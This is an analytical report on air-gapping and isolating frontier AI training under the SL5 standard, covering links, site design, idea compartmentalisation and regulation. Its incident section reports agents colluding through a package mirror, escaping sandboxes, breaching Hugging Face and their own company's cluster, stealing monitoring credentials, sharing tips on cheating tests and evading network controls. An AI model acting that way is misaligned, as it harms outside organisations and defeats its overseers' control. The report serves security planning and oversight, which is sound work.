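Each delivery still has to be secure. Two enclaves that each send one disk a day make 730 shipments a year. A thief who already had an older copy of the model might be able to update it with a stolen gradient, though the gradient alone would not reveal the model. Once suitable chips exist, the chips at one site would ideally encrypt the data so that only the chips at the other could decrypt it. Malware that had taken over one site could also use the disks to spread to another.

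### Could an encrypted link withstand a state?

Links between enclaves are banned because Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several encryptors in series. They ask outside specialists to analyze the question. If such a connection can be secured, the main reason for using couriers disappears.

The case for links starts with government practice. The requirement for two suppliers follows the "Rule of Two" in the US National Security Agency (NSA) programme for protecting classified information with commercial products. Government agencies and their contractors can also buy encryptors certified to a higher NSA standard than the commercial one in the draft. Thiergart and colleagues would prefer these if the government cooperates. Another open question they list is whether the commercial standard is enough.

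The objection is that the assumed attacker can spend years collecting unknown flaws and can tamper with equipment before delivery. Two encryptors provide much less protection if they share a weakness. An attacker with a 10 percent chance of defeating each one would defeat both 1 percent of the time if the chances were independent, but close to 10 percent if both manufacturers used the same faulty chip or software library. An attacker who defeated both could extract all 2 terabytes of weights in under three hours at 1.7 gigabits per second.

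Disks carried by courier also rely on encryption, so any doubt about encryption in general applies to them too. But an encryptor is a running device on a line that an attacker can reach at any hour, while a disk gives the attacker no live connection into the enclave. The company can also notice if a disk goes missing, though perhaps not if somebody copies it on the way.

Low-communication training would make an encrypted link easier to build. If one encryptor could handle 100 gigabits per second, Epoch AI's 6-petabit-per-second links would need 60,000 encryptors from each of the two suppliers at each end. A link of 2 to 5 gigabits per second would need one from each supplier at each end. If the security analysis is favourable, a slow, heavily encrypted link between enclaves would be a much better way to spread pre-training than a daily courier.

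### The alternative of one very large site

A company could also avoid the problem by doing all its training at one site. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer this even without security rules, because training is simpler and fewer connections can fail. It mentions a 1.8-gigawatt site in Wyoming that its developer, Crusoe, says is designed to grow to 10 gigawatts.

Ten gigawatts is more than the largest US power plant can produce and more than some states consume. The country's highest-capacity transmission corridors carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. Timing is also a problem. A company that applied for a large grid connection at the end of 2026 and waited 55 months would get an answer in mid-2031, at least two years after the task force wants SL5 to be possible.

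A training run that takes 100 days on 10 gigawatts would take 500 days if a company could get only 2 gigawatts in one place. A company could instead do all its pre-training at its largest site and give the other enclaves work that tolerates delay. Epoch AI expects much of a 10-gigawatt cluster's capacity to go to reinforcement learning and to generating training data. If pre-training needed only 30 percent of the total, the main site would need 3 gigawatts, which is still enormous but much easier to find than 10. But an attack or power failure there would stop all pre-training, and the other enclaves could take over only if they had enough chips and a recent copy of the weights.

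## What isolation do AI companies use today, and what did the breaches of 2026 show?

OpenAI and Anthropic isolate their models mainly with software, and both leave some connections open. In 2026, AI agents at both companies got past such boundaries and broke into other organisations' systems. In the best-documented cases, the agents used a connection the company had approved or left open by mistake. The breaches are therefore strong evidence about how exceptions fail, but only indirect evidence about air gaps.

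### Where the companies stood in 2025

In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were just finishing SL2 and working towards a solid SL3. A few might have started on parts of SL4, while others were much further behind. This was her own impression, since companies don't publish their level. She added that some researchers still kept model weights on their own laptops and other machines, but she expected companies to phase this out.

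Two months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had moved some of its proprietary technology to offline computers. The company had also adopted a "deny-by-default" internet policy, according to a summary by Dataconomy (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) notes that the newspaper relied on unnamed people close to OpenAI. The main worry was that Chinese rivals would steal ideas. McKay's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* describes a related policy, "information tenting", which limited who could see sensitive algorithms or discuss them in shared offices.

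The systems where OpenAI trained and tested its agents still had approved routes to the internet a year later, so they were evidently not among the offline ones.

Anthropic began limiting outgoing data in May 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its "Critical" level of dangerous capability. At the level below, it mainly restricts release. The model that did most of the damage in July 2026 was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release check would not have covered it.

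### How OpenAI's agents reached the internet

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with tools such as a shell and a browser. Many of the sandboxes had no direct internet access. The agents installed packages through Artifactory, a mirror that OpenAI ran on its own servers. The mirror could connect to the internet to fetch packages it did not yet have.

According to OpenAI's incident report, some agents in training runs in May had tasks that required files they could not reach. One left a note on the mirror asking other agents to upload a missing file. Others found such notes and added their own, and the mirror became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately. They could do this without exploiting a flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same login. By May 26, agents had also found a flaw that let them send requests to the internet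 through the mirror.

An internal team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the later alarms did not understand its significance. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert about the agents, and on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic crashed the mirror, and OpenAI then discovered that someone had gained administrator access to it. The company took the mirror offline, cancelled the agents' logins and blocked the flaws it had found. Testing resumed on July 7. The next day, agents got back onto the internet through a flaw that nobody had known about.

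In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and those made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents reasoned that Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own code on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of these agents already had the answer they needed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and the attack did not improve their scores.

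Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, but only from July 7 to 13. METR found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

On July 9, an agent that had broken out of its sandbox tried to reach the internet directly, and OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the mirror, which was an approved service. A deny-by-default policy like the one reported in 2025 would not have prevented this, because OpenAI had allowed the mirror's connection as an exception.

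The agents also attacked OpenAI. By July 19, they had administrator access to one of its research clusters and had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On July 20, eight weeks after the agents first got onto the internet, OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to them.

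### Other boundaries that failed

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported. Meta has described similar behaviour by its models. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its cyber tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions, which included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

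Agents can communicate without breaking into a private system. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used an outside wiki to exchange tips on cheating in their tests.

After July, OpenAI removed the mirror from its research sandboxes and gave its most advanced models a stored copy of the web instead of the live one. On September 20, a model in training still got out by exploiting a configuration mistake in DNS, the service that translates website names into network addresses, and reached another company's chatbot.

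| Incident | Intended restriction | What failed | What an air gap would have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, May to July | No direct internet access | An approved package mirror with its own internet connection | No route to Hugging Face; the attacks on OpenAI's own systems would still have been possible |
| Anthropic's tests, from April | Attacks confined to test targets | A misconfiguration | No route to real organisations |
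| OpenAI's training run, September 20 | Access only to a stored copy of the web | A configuration mistake in DNS | No route to the chatbot |

The last column assumes that the gap held, but even classified networks have unintended connections to the outside. If somebody accidentally connects one to the internet for an hour, nothing will probably happen, because no attacker is watching. Thousands of agents that probe their surroundings whenever they get stuck would be much more likely to notice the connection.

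### Which parts of the SL5 design the breaches tested

On an air-gapped network, the package mirror would have had no internet connection for agents to use. Agents could still have used it as a message board, and could also have taken it over and altered the packages that other machines installed.

The breaches are a more direct test of the SL5 Standard's confined environments, because OpenAI's sandboxes had much the same purpose. The agents broke out of the sandboxes within days. On an SL5 Network, the same agents would then have reached the company's research systems, with only the Weight Enclave's own barriers between them and the weights.

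No incident tested a Weight Enclave or the kind of attacker that SL5 assumes. OpenAI's agents were looking for test answers, and the company's investigators found little evidence that the agents had tried to hide from human reviewers. A state's hackers would make hiding a priority. If OpenAI took eight weeks to understand what its own agents were doing, it would probably have taken much longer to find a careful intruder.

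### OpenAI's offline world

In August, OpenAI began moving its riskiest research code into stronger virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, describes an "offline world" for its most advanced models, a large indexed copy of web material that they can search and browse during training. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the models keep their browsers and coding tools but can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has approved.

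OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for most testing. This suggests that agents in an air-gapped laboratory could still learn to use the web from a stored copy. It is weaker evidence of how isolation would affect researchers, because OpenAI restricts the models in training, not the people developing them.

OpenAI's offline setup is not an air gap either. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 18, 2026) refers to network perimeters that "cut the entire cluster off from the internet". But after the July breach, OpenAI kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. It then had teams of agents attack its defences, and they gained limited internet access through flaws in almost every one of these services. OpenAI has since patched the software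 and tightened the network rules.

The same agents escaped from virtual machines and found a way to signal to each other through shared hardware. OpenAI said they did not find an easy way to reach the internet without the monitors noticing, according to ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). But in October, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

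OpenAI also relies on stopping a breach quickly. If its monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically, and a model's output ends within 35 seconds of an order to stop (日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026)). About 4 gigabytes could leave in that time over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is a tiny part of a multi-terabyte model but more than enough for any password or research idea. The 35 seconds also don't include the time the company takes to notice the problem.

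Disconnecting these systems from the internet would be difficult, according to people who have worked on them. An OpenAI security engineer, posting anonymously in September, said that training needs many different tools and resources and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that a company would in effect have to move its research teams into the data centres, "in Iowa" or wherever they were. Both comments appear in InfoCom's *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο* (2026).

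A month after the engineer's post, OpenAI had taken its most advanced models off the live internet during training, so this part of the problem was evidently solvable. Adler's objection is harder to dismiss. The SL5 Standard would let staff work from secure offices in cities, but only if the encrypted links to distant data centres can withstand attacks by a state.

Anthropic had begun limiting its newest models' access to the live internet about two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, InfoCom adds.

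### What the pauses cost

Right after the July breach, OpenAI paused its most advanced models on research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. Staff restored a more limited way to run code fairly quickly, then decided case by case which workloads could safely restart, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also shut down the whole family of models behind the attack and locked away their weights.

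OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until August 28. In mid-August, a significant number of jobs involving Astra, its next major model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first. It described the cost and delay to research as "great" but did not quantify either.

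After the September 20 escape, OpenAI again halted training and testing of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company resumed on October 1. Before restarting, OpenAI fixed the flaws its test agents had found and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

Restarting may also become slower. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during that pause, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. The evidence OpenAI considers now includes large-scale attacks by its own agents.

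The two pauses in training add up to 25 days, about a third of the time between July 20 and October 1. That figure leaves out the jobs that waited longer and the staff who moved from research to security. However, it overstates the loss in one respect, because other work continued during at least the first pause.

Some of the overhead is permanent. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored, so about one chip in six would be used for monitoring.

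Anthropic, by contrast, said in mid-August that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On August 31 it reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. The two statements are compatible, since pausing some environments is not pausing a model, but Anthropic still lost research time because it could not trust its boundaries.

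### Would isolation have saved time, or would better configuration have been enough?

There is good evidence that OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face breach without an air gap. It could have given each agent its own login, or kept the mirror from fetching anything at an agent's request. Staff could also have stopped the test when the alarm went off on June 27, two weeks before the attack. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasises these missed warnings. The UK's AI Security Institute handled its own case much better. On July 28, it noticed unusual data transfers by OpenAI models it was testing and contained the activity within about an hour, according to OpenAI.

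OpenAI had also left off protections it already used elsewhere. It did not run its systems for monitoring the models' written reasoning on the July tests. The company calculates that the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. In another experiment, the instructions and software it uses with customers made models over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during the same test.

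Later breaches make better configuration look less reliable as a long-term plan. OpenAI repaired the mirror in early July, but agents got out again a day after testing resumed. It redesigned its research network in August, but a model got out on September 20, and OpenAI's own agents then found flaws in almost every remaining service. Each repair dealt with the known problem, but the next model or test exposed another. A company whose researchers change their systems every day will keep making configuration mistakes, and its models are getting better at finding them.

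A full air gap would have kept the agents away from Hugging Face and the outside chatbot, but it might not have prevented the pauses. The agents could still have taken over OpenAI's mirror and a research cluster, and the company would have had to rebuild both. OpenAI said it also slowed down in August because of evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyber capability. It would have had that evidence even with an air gap.

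Even on the generous assumption that isolation would have saved all 25 days, a company that loses 10 percent of its speed to isolation gives up that much progress every 250 days. It would roughly break even if such pauses happened once every eight months. If isolation slows the company by 40 percent, pauses would have to happen about every two months to justify it on speed alone.

OpenAI's middle course looks better than either extreme for this problem. The company removes live internet access from the places where models train, which is where the agents caused trouble, while its researchers stay connected. This requires no shielded offices, escorts or couriers. But it offers little protection against a state that gets in through an employee's account and looks for the weights, so the breaches of 2026 do not show whether companies need a physical air gap.

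## When should isolation begin, and how much of a company should it cover?

OpenAI limited the burden of isolation by applying it only where its models train. A company that fears a state's spies can instead isolate only its finished models, isolate the weights but leave research ideas on ordinary systems, or prepare for full isolation and delay the switch. Preparation hardly slows research and is worth starting in almost any case. Choosing when to switch is harder, because a company that waits too long may already have lost its weights to a thief, but one that switches before its rivals may fall behind them.

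### Isolating only finished models

A finished model is easier to isolate than one in development because nobody has to change it any more. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, proposes SL5 facilities built solely to run trained models. The design has four main features:

- Partitions divide the facility's systems, so that an intruder who takes over one does not control the rest.
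- Data diodes make connections one-way.
- Formally verified (mathematically proven) protocols govern transfers between partitions.
- The software is fixed, so nobody adds or changes programs while the facility is in use.

In such a building, a request might enter through one diode, pass through a partition that checks its format, and then reach the partition with the weights. The answer would leave through a second diode. An intruder couldn't take data out through the first diode, but could try to hide pieces of the weights in the answers leaving through the second. The transfer rules therefore have to restrict what counts as an answer and how much data may leave.

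Comer, who works at RAND, and Young made similar choices in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (2026). They started from a generic data centre, removed every step and feature they could do without, set rules for what remained, and repeated the process. They ended up with custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, few physical deliveries and hardly any staff on site. They also accepted a service that is sometimes slow or unavailable. They think adding security controls to a general-purpose data centre has "limited upside".

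Fixed software works well for serving a model because every request runs the same program. A question about tax law and a request for a poem go through the same calculations with the same weights. The company can spend months reviewing that program and then leave it unchanged until the next model arrives.

Research often involves changing the program itself. An agent that wants to fine-tune a model with a new ten-line scoring formula could get the formula into a Weight Enclave once it had been tested and signed by a person. A facility with fixed software would not accept it at all. Message delays would also slow debugging. If a script needs 30 corrections, and each requires a one-minute message in both directions, debugging takes an hour. Researchers could still send a fixed-software facility long, self-contained jobs, such as summarising a thousand papers overnight.

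RAND accepts that these restrictions limit the design's use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It also claims that companies or governments could build such facilities today with proven technology, although in 2024 it said that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Both statements could be true, since a single building with one purpose is far easier to secure than a whole company, but the newer claim will remain untested until somebody builds a prototype.

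The larger weakness is that the weights exist before the model is finished. If training takes 100 days on a connected network, a thief could copy a nearly complete checkpoint on day 95. Researchers will also want a copy of the finished model to study, and a thief could steal that copy instead.

Sealing a finished model does little to keep the weights secret unless the company also protected them during training. Even if a copy of the weights has leaked, sealing the model can still help a government agency hide its questions from spies and be sure that nobody has tampered with the answers.

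### What stays exposed when only the weights are isolated

A company could instead keep the weights on isolated machines from the start of training and leave everything else connected. Its researchers would keep their laptops, chat channels and conferences, but most of the company's ideas would remain where a spy could reach them.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* covers the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new model architecture or training recipe. Between 2012 and 2023, such ideas halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to nearly tripling the available computing power each year.

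Suppose a company that is a year ahead in its ideas spends $3 billion on computing power to train a model. A rival without those ideas would need about $9 billion to match it. A rival that stole all of them would need $3 billion, and one that stole the weights would only have to pay to run the model. The weights are therefore more useful to a thief who wants this particular model, but the ideas would also make the thief's later models cheaper. To use the ideas, the thief needs chips, data and capable engineers, which a leading state is likely to have.

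RAND lists 44 ways to steal such ideas. Thirty-eight come from its earlier work on model weights, and the other six matter mainly because people can see ideas and talk about them. These six include reading a screen over someone's shoulder, learning secrets from former employees, and drawing secrets out of current employees in conversation. The experts RAND consulted were more worried about human spying than about any other category. Some pointed out that an idea as important as the transformer, the architecture behind today's leading language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

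Neither a cap on outgoing data nor an air gap would stop a leak of that kind.

It can still be reasonable to protect ideas less than weights. RAND gives the example of a company that aims for SL4 for its weights but only SL2 for its ideas. How long an idea stays valuable should influence the decision. If rivals are likely to discover a technique within two months, a company gains little by restricting its work for a year to protect it. Other techniques stay valuable for years, and a company may not know at first which kind it has.

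### What it would take to protect ideas too

RAND describes five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, for the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5. The main measure is compartmentalisation, dividing information into groups that only named people may see. RAND gives the example of Dr. Chen, a fictional researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how well another team's secret training recipe works with different kinds of data.

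| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What an attacker gets by taking over her account or her team's systems |
|---|---|---|
| No compartments | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a busy Slack channel | The recipe |
| ISL1 | She reads the recipe in the other team's files | The recipe, and other teams' work |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who shares a summary | Her own team's work and the summary |
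| ISL3 | A researcher with access to the recipe writes a sanitised summary, and software logs the transfer and raises an alert | The same, with a higher risk of detection |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the summary, which carries a hidden marker unique to her | The same, but investigators can trace a leak |
| ISL5 | An administrator relays her request, and staff hand over the answer on removable media under a two-person rule | The same, with no digital route to the other team |

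ISL2 takes little effort, since managers only have to stop sharing everything with everyone. The higher levels take up researchers' time. Suppose 500 researchers each make two requests like Dr. Chen's every week. If a colleague needs two hours to write each summary and two approvers need half an hour each, the requests take 3,000 hours a week, the full working time of 75 people. Agents could write the summaries, but somebody would still have to decide what each one may reveal.

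Dr. Chen also gets an answer only to the question she thought to ask. If her data would fix a different problem with the recipe, the connection may go unnoticed because nobody sees both the data and the recipe. RAND concedes that this is a particular problem in AI, where researchers often combine ideas from several areas. Its ISL5 forbids anyone from working in two of the most sensitive compartments at once.

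ISL5 also bans remote work on protected ideas, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. Only people cleared by a single country would have access; RAND gives cleared US persons as an example. This conflicts with the advice of Thiergart, who thinks companies could not replace their many foreign staff and opposes dividing information so finely. ISL5 is meant to protect research ideas as well as weights, but under Thiergart's approach that protection would depend more on vetting staff than on separating them.

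Neither side has measured how much isolation would slow research. RAND consulted 20 experts, but only one listed AI research as a field of expertise, so the group was well placed to judge how spies work but less able to judge the slowdown. Its members mostly agreed that the strictest measures would be costly but disagreed about whether the protection was worth it.

Agents complicate compartmentalisation further. RAND warns that a coding assistant with access to all of a company's code may show one team's secrets to another. The company could give each compartment its own agents, which could read only that compartment's files. This would work better than it does with people in one respect, because a new copy of an agent has no memory of other compartments' work, while a researcher who changes teams takes her knowledge with her. The company would lose this advantage if it trained its next model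 on every compartment's work, because that model might reveal any of it. From ISL2 upwards, RAND wants companies to control which ideas enter training data.

A sensible compromise for most companies would be to protect the weights much more strongly than ideas, using ISL2 across the company and ISL3 for a few techniques that rivals are unlikely to find soon. Ideas would still be exposed to a determined state, but the company would avoid most of the damage to collaboration.

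### Preparing now and isolating later

The SL5 Task Force wants to make a later switch possible. Thiergart and colleagues aim for companies to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the task force, gives a range of three to six months. Either target is realistic only if the slowest preparations are already complete:

- Secure buildings need specialised construction and a demanding approval process. RAND expects this to take years at ISL5, which has similar requirements. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* also emphasises that decisions made while planning and constructing a data centre affect its security.
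- Chip makers need years to add security features, so companies have to request them while a chip's architecture is still being designed.
- Vetting takes time for each person. A company that can complete ten of the most demanding checks a week would need 50 weeks for 500 researchers.

These preparations cost a lot of money but take up very little research time. A shielded office doesn't slow anyone down while it is empty, and a chip that can reject unsigned code can run any code until the company turns that feature on.

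Many other preparations are cheap. Yonatan Cale suggests several in *Things I’d suggest to an AI lab CISO* (chief information security officer). A company could lay extra network cables and leave them unused. With its staff's consent, it could also log which outside domains they visit and look for replacements. For example, it could download a copy of Wikipedia, or buy some employees a separate personal computer for social media and see whether they like it. The security team can delegate each domain as a small project.

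Cale also recommends trying restricted ways of working before anyone has to use them. Engineers might test a tool that gives them safer access to model weights, perhaps by having a colleague approve each request. If they find it too slow, they can return to the old method while the security team improves the tool. A company that waits until security is urgent has to impose whatever it can build quickly.

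| Area | What a company can do now | What it can leave until it decides to isolate |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Lay extra cables | Connect them and remove outside links |
| Outside websites | Log their use and find replacements | Block them |
| Access to weights | Test and improve a restricted tool | Make everyone use it |
| Offices | Open one for people who like to work from home | Require protected work to take place in secure offices |
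| Chips | Order models with the necessary features | Reject unsigned code |
| Staff | Begin vetting | Restrict access to those who passed |

Cale calls his suggestions toy examples and assumes that the company is happy to spend money on the problem. The suggestions would reveal many practical difficulties early. A log of agents' traffic would probably be more useful than one of employees' browsing, since agents fetch packages and documents all day. But a log shows only what people and agents needed last month, and separate trials don't show how the restrictions work together. A company could test the combination by having one team work under all the restrictions for a week.

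### What a late switch risks

Isolating a company's network does not recover model weights that have already been stolen. If a state took them a month earlier, isolation would protect only later models. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that concluded that neither existing data centres nor the AI companies could prevent such a theft.

Six months is also a long time at the current pace of AI development. Between February and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research led by Claude rose from less than 1 percent to 26 percent. Someone who looked only at the February figure would have seen little reason to isolate anything. A company therefore has to base its decision on what its models might be able to do six months later.

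Ideally, a company should switch to an isolated network before it starts training the first model that needs SL5 protection, so that the model is never on a network that is easier to steal from. But the company then has to accept the slowdown from isolation months before the model exists, when nobody can be sure how capable it will be.

The company may also already have an undetected intruder, whose malware could move into the isolated network along with the company's code. Rebuilding important systems from clean copies reduces that risk but would be hard to fit into six months alongside the other work.

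A foreign state might even delay the preparations. China makes many of the generators and transformers that data centres need, and the report in TIME predicted that deliveries would slow. A company that left construction until last would suffer most. In 2024, RAND called for immediate investment in case AI capabilities rose quickly.

An agreed trigger would make it harder to keep postponing the decision. For example, a company could commit to switching before it trains any model that it expects to lead half of its research. However, the company would be judging its own progress and could raise the threshold when the time came. An outside evaluator could reduce that risk, but only if it had access to the company's unpublished results.

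### Who would accept being slower?

Sella Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will not invest enough in security on their own. Nevo's reasons are that a company bears only part of the harm if somebody steals or tampers with its model, and that it falls behind if it spends heavily on security and its competitors don't.

If isolation slows a company by 20 percent for a year, the company ends the year 2.4 months behind where it would have been. That could be a large part of its lead, since IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) estimates that frontier models are on average only months ahead of Chinese or open-weight ones.

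Theft could wipe out the entire lead over the thief at once. With a six-month lead, isolation that slowed research by 20 percent would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of theft that year by more than 40 percentage points. If it slowed research by only 5 percent, the threshold would be 10 points. The decision therefore depends heavily on the size of the slowdown, though this calculation leaves out other harms of theft, such as misuse of the model.

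The company and its government would also do this calculation differently. The slowdown from isolation helps all of the company's rivals, including domestic ones, while theft by a foreign state mainly helps companies in that state. A US company might therefore prefer to risk theft even when isolation would be better for the United States. If every US company had to isolate, none would lose ground to the others, though all might lose ground to companies abroad.

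People with experience of high-security systems sometimes object that companies will never adopt such rules. They say managers ask for protection against states, hear what it requires and refuse, then install something much weaker and treat it as equivalent.

Recent events only partly support this. Anthropic began limiting outgoing data in 2025, and OpenAI took its most advanced models off the live internet during training in 2026. Companies will evidently accept some isolation when they have a strong reason. But OpenAI acted after its agents broke into another company, and a theft by a state might never become public. OpenAI also kept several connections that its own test agents then exploited, which is close to the weak substitute sceptics predict.

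The best answer to the objection is that companies don't have to accept everything at once. A board that would refuse to isolate its researchers this year might still pay for a secure building. But the sceptics could turn out to be right when the time comes to use it.

### What a government could require

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND, 2025) examines seven US security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. The bodies that set up these regimes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate security. The paper also compares four approaches for AI.

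| Approach | Who has to meet the standard | Security achieved | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A law enforced by a regulator | All developers of high-risk models | High | High |
| Approval for federal use | Companies that want to sell AI to the US government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Companies that volunteer | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low |

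These ratings are the researchers' judgements. Only the first approach explicitly aims to protect models against states. The regulator could inspect sites, run its own break-in tests and suspend a company's operations. It would need new legislation from Congress. Mitch and colleagues warn that very strict rules could hold back innovation, keep out small firms and weaken US competitiveness.

A law could avoid much of this by covering only the few developers whose models a state would spend heavily to steal. It could also require those developers to be ready for isolation without isolating yet. An inspector can check whether a secure building exists and whether staff have passed their vetting. The developers would have to pay for the preparations, but their researchers could keep working as before.

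Federal purchasing would probably be a weak incentive for full isolation, because a company that gains most from using its best model for its own research could decline the contract. Faster access to electricity might be more persuasive, since large US data centres can wait more than four years for a grid connection. IFP has proposed a bargain of this kind, offering companies speed in exchange for security. It notes that the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, has so far issued only voluntary guidance on data centre security.

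Any of these approaches needs a standard to enforce. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviews existing standards for gaps. It treats data centres that train frontier models as a distinct class of infrastructure, because they concentrate so much value in one place and have to withstand both states and sophisticated insiders. If a law required only an ordinary data centre standard, companies could comply and still be easy targets for a state.

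The US government has begun work on this problem. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a public draft from July, draws on experience with supercomputers to identify threats and gaps, and makes basic recommendations. The draft follows the Trump administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm alert. The SL5 Standard is more demanding, but it is also a draft and leaves important thresholds blank.

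Waiting for a perfect standard would be a mistake. The SL5 Standard extends NIST's catalogue, so regulators and companies don't have to start from nothing. A first law could require the parts that are already clear, such as secure construction and vetting, and postpone the cap on outgoing data until someone has tested one at full scale.

### What public money could build

Nevo proposes a national sprint, coordinated from the White House, to develop the technology and facilities for SL5. Defence researchers would work on replacing insecure software, and the government would share some of its methods for making hardware tamper-resistant. Government hackers would attack strategically important AI systems every quarter, using methods that commercial testers can't use. Other agencies would develop vetting for AI staff. Nuclear regulation offers a legal precedent for such vetting.

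The buildings would be the largest cost. Nevo wants small pilot facilities first, then full-scale SL5 data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would run them, much like the US national laboratories.

Public funding would address the complaint that a company pays for security while the whole country benefits. Nevo also argues that having the option to isolate does not by itself slow AI progress, so companies have little reason to oppose the early stages. But a company may hesitate to put its most valuable model in a government-owned building, especially if the company sells abroad. Nevo's plan also lets companies use the same technology in their own buildings, which would suit them better but require them to pay more of the cost.

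The pilots would test guards, vetting and hardware, but not how well researchers and their agents can work there, because they would run models without pre-training them. Nevo intends the pilots to train staff and resolve design problems before full-scale construction, and to serve as emergency shelters for models found to need protection after training. Adding a few dozen researchers and their agents to one pilot would cost little compared with a full-scale facility, and would let companies measure how much the facility slows research and plan for it.
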